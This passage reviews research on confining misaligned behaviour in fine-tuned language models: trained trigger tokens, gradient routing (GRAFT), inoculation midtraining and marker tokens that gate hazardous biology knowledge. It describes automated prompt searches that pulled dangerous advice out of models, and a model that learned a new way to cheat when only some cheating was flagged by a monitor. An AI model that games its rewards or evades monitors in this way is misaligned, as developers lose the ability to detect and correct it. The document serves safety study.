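The choice of word can matter a lot, though. Four words trained the same way for this task on Qwen gave rates between 4% and 14%, and Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to choose the best one in advance. But for sports and finance advice, the three words they tried on each model gave nearly the same results.

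Another control trained the English label on the same question pairs, using a small LoRA because the words of the label already had embeddings. This made the label more dangerous. Misalignment under the typed label rose from 17.9% to 25.7% on average, while danger without it hardly changed. A stronger association with the trait therefore helps only if users cannot type the label. (The LoRA had more than 100 times as many trainable numbers as the new word, so the comparison is only approximate.)

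### Why typed text rarely reaches the behaviour

Africa and Holmes compared the model's internal state under ⟨z⟩ with its states under about 1,040 typed prompts. They divided the distance from the ⟨z⟩ state to the nearest typed state by the typical distance between neighbouring typed states. In 12 runs on sports and finance, this ratio ranged from 2.7 to 24.1. For 95% of the typed prompts, it was at most 2.1.

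Most of this separation came from the LoRA training. With the trained rows attached to the original models, the ratio was only 0.8 on Gemma and 1.3 on OLMo, well within the range for typed prompts. On OLMo, the trained input row stayed close to the row for "thing", with a cosine similarity of about 0.77. The trained embedding provides a distinct signal that the LoRA has to learn to respond to.

Separation also isn't enough by itself. In the sycophancy task, the ⟨z⟩ state was just as clearly separate, but the models accepted wrong answers even without a label.

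### The behaviour is still there

Putting the removed row back into a deployed model made its advice reckless again, with danger at least 0.5 above the original model's level. The fine-tuned model had therefore kept the behaviour, which is useful if a developer wants trusted staff to have access to it.

Hand-written prompts mostly failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour. On sports and finance, the most effective of 21 prompts raised the danger score by at most 0.02 compared with the original model. The protection was weaker on medical advice, where one prompt raised Gemma's score by 0.27. An automated search that built prompts using the model's weights was more successful. It got Gemma to give believable dangerous advice in up to 70.5% of answers about sports and OLMo in up to 41.5%, but Qwen in only 4%. Africa and Holmes think an ordinary filter would catch these prompts, since they look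 very irregular or ask for bad advice directly. Someone with the weights could also remove the effects of safety training in other ways, so the method is best suited to models that users reach only through an online service.

### Deleting the behaviour instead

Gradient routing is meant to confine unwanted behaviour to weights that the developer can delete. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested the method in a small simulated world, among other settings. When they could check 5% of the outcomes there, gradient routing did about as well as other methods did when they could check 30%.

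Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted gradient routing to language models in a method called GRAFT. They add two sets of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to delete. If a monitor flags an example as bad, that example updates only the set to be deleted, while other examples update both. In one test with Qwen3 8B, the monitor could recognise only one of three ways to cheat. Penalising flagged answers taught the model to cheat in another way about 26% of the time. With GRAFT, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

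When Africa and Holmes compared GRAFT with the trained word, GRAFT gave less unwanted behaviour without a label in 11 of the 12 main combinations of model and task. The automated search also failed against GRAFT, with at most 2.5% of answers giving believable dangerous advice. But the harmful examples also taught the wanted behaviour, so deleting the neurons removed part of both. On sports, Gemma included historical background in only 12.7% of its answers with GRAFT, compared with 89.2% with the trained word. GRAFT did better on OLMo, at 75.7% compared with 48.8%. GRAFT received a correct flag for every harmful example, so the comparison did not test its main advantage, which is coping with a monitor that misses some.

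### Learned markers that train the whole model

A new token can also get its meaning from training that changes every weight. O'Brien, Young and colleagues did this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), during midtraining, the stage just before a model learns to hold conversations. They trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these documents, AI systems behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, which the new token names, and behave well everywhere else. They later fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that put the model in this mode.

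Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no special midtraining. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on broader misalignment. But when reinforcement learning rewarded only dangerous advice, the best version of the new method kept misalignment low in every run, while ordinary inoculation failed in at least one.

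The results also depended heavily on the setup. Using six times as many invented documents raised the rate of risky advice, and the method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model. English prompts that described a similar mode without using the token raised the rate from 21% to between 38% and 51%.

Africa and Holmes suggest that the method did worse because it lacked fine-tuning under the trained token. This seems mistaken, since O'Brien and colleagues did include the token in their fine-tuning prompts. Two other differences are more likely causes. O'Brien and colleagues surrounded the token with English, which users can type, and their final fine-tuning had no clean examples under ordinary prompts.

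Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, use a marker token to control access to dangerous knowledge. During further pretraining on biology papers, they put the marker before the sentences that a scoring method rated hazardous, about 40% of all sentences. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when its reply began with the marker and to refuse them otherwise. The marker never appears when the model is in use.

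On Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while accuracy on a set of general and biology questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. When the model was trained only to refuse, accuracy on the hazardous test fell further, to 1.9%, but accuracy on the other questions also fell, to 47.9%. Lee and colleagues argue that a model can refuse more selectively if it still knows the hazardous answers. In support, they found that models trained on more accurate hazardous answers were better at distinguishing dangerous questions from harmless ones.

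Typing the marker into a question did not unlock the answers, because the model had learned to respond to it only at the start of its reply. But the knowledge remains in the weights, so Lee and colleagues limit their claims to models whose provider controls the weights and the tokenizer.
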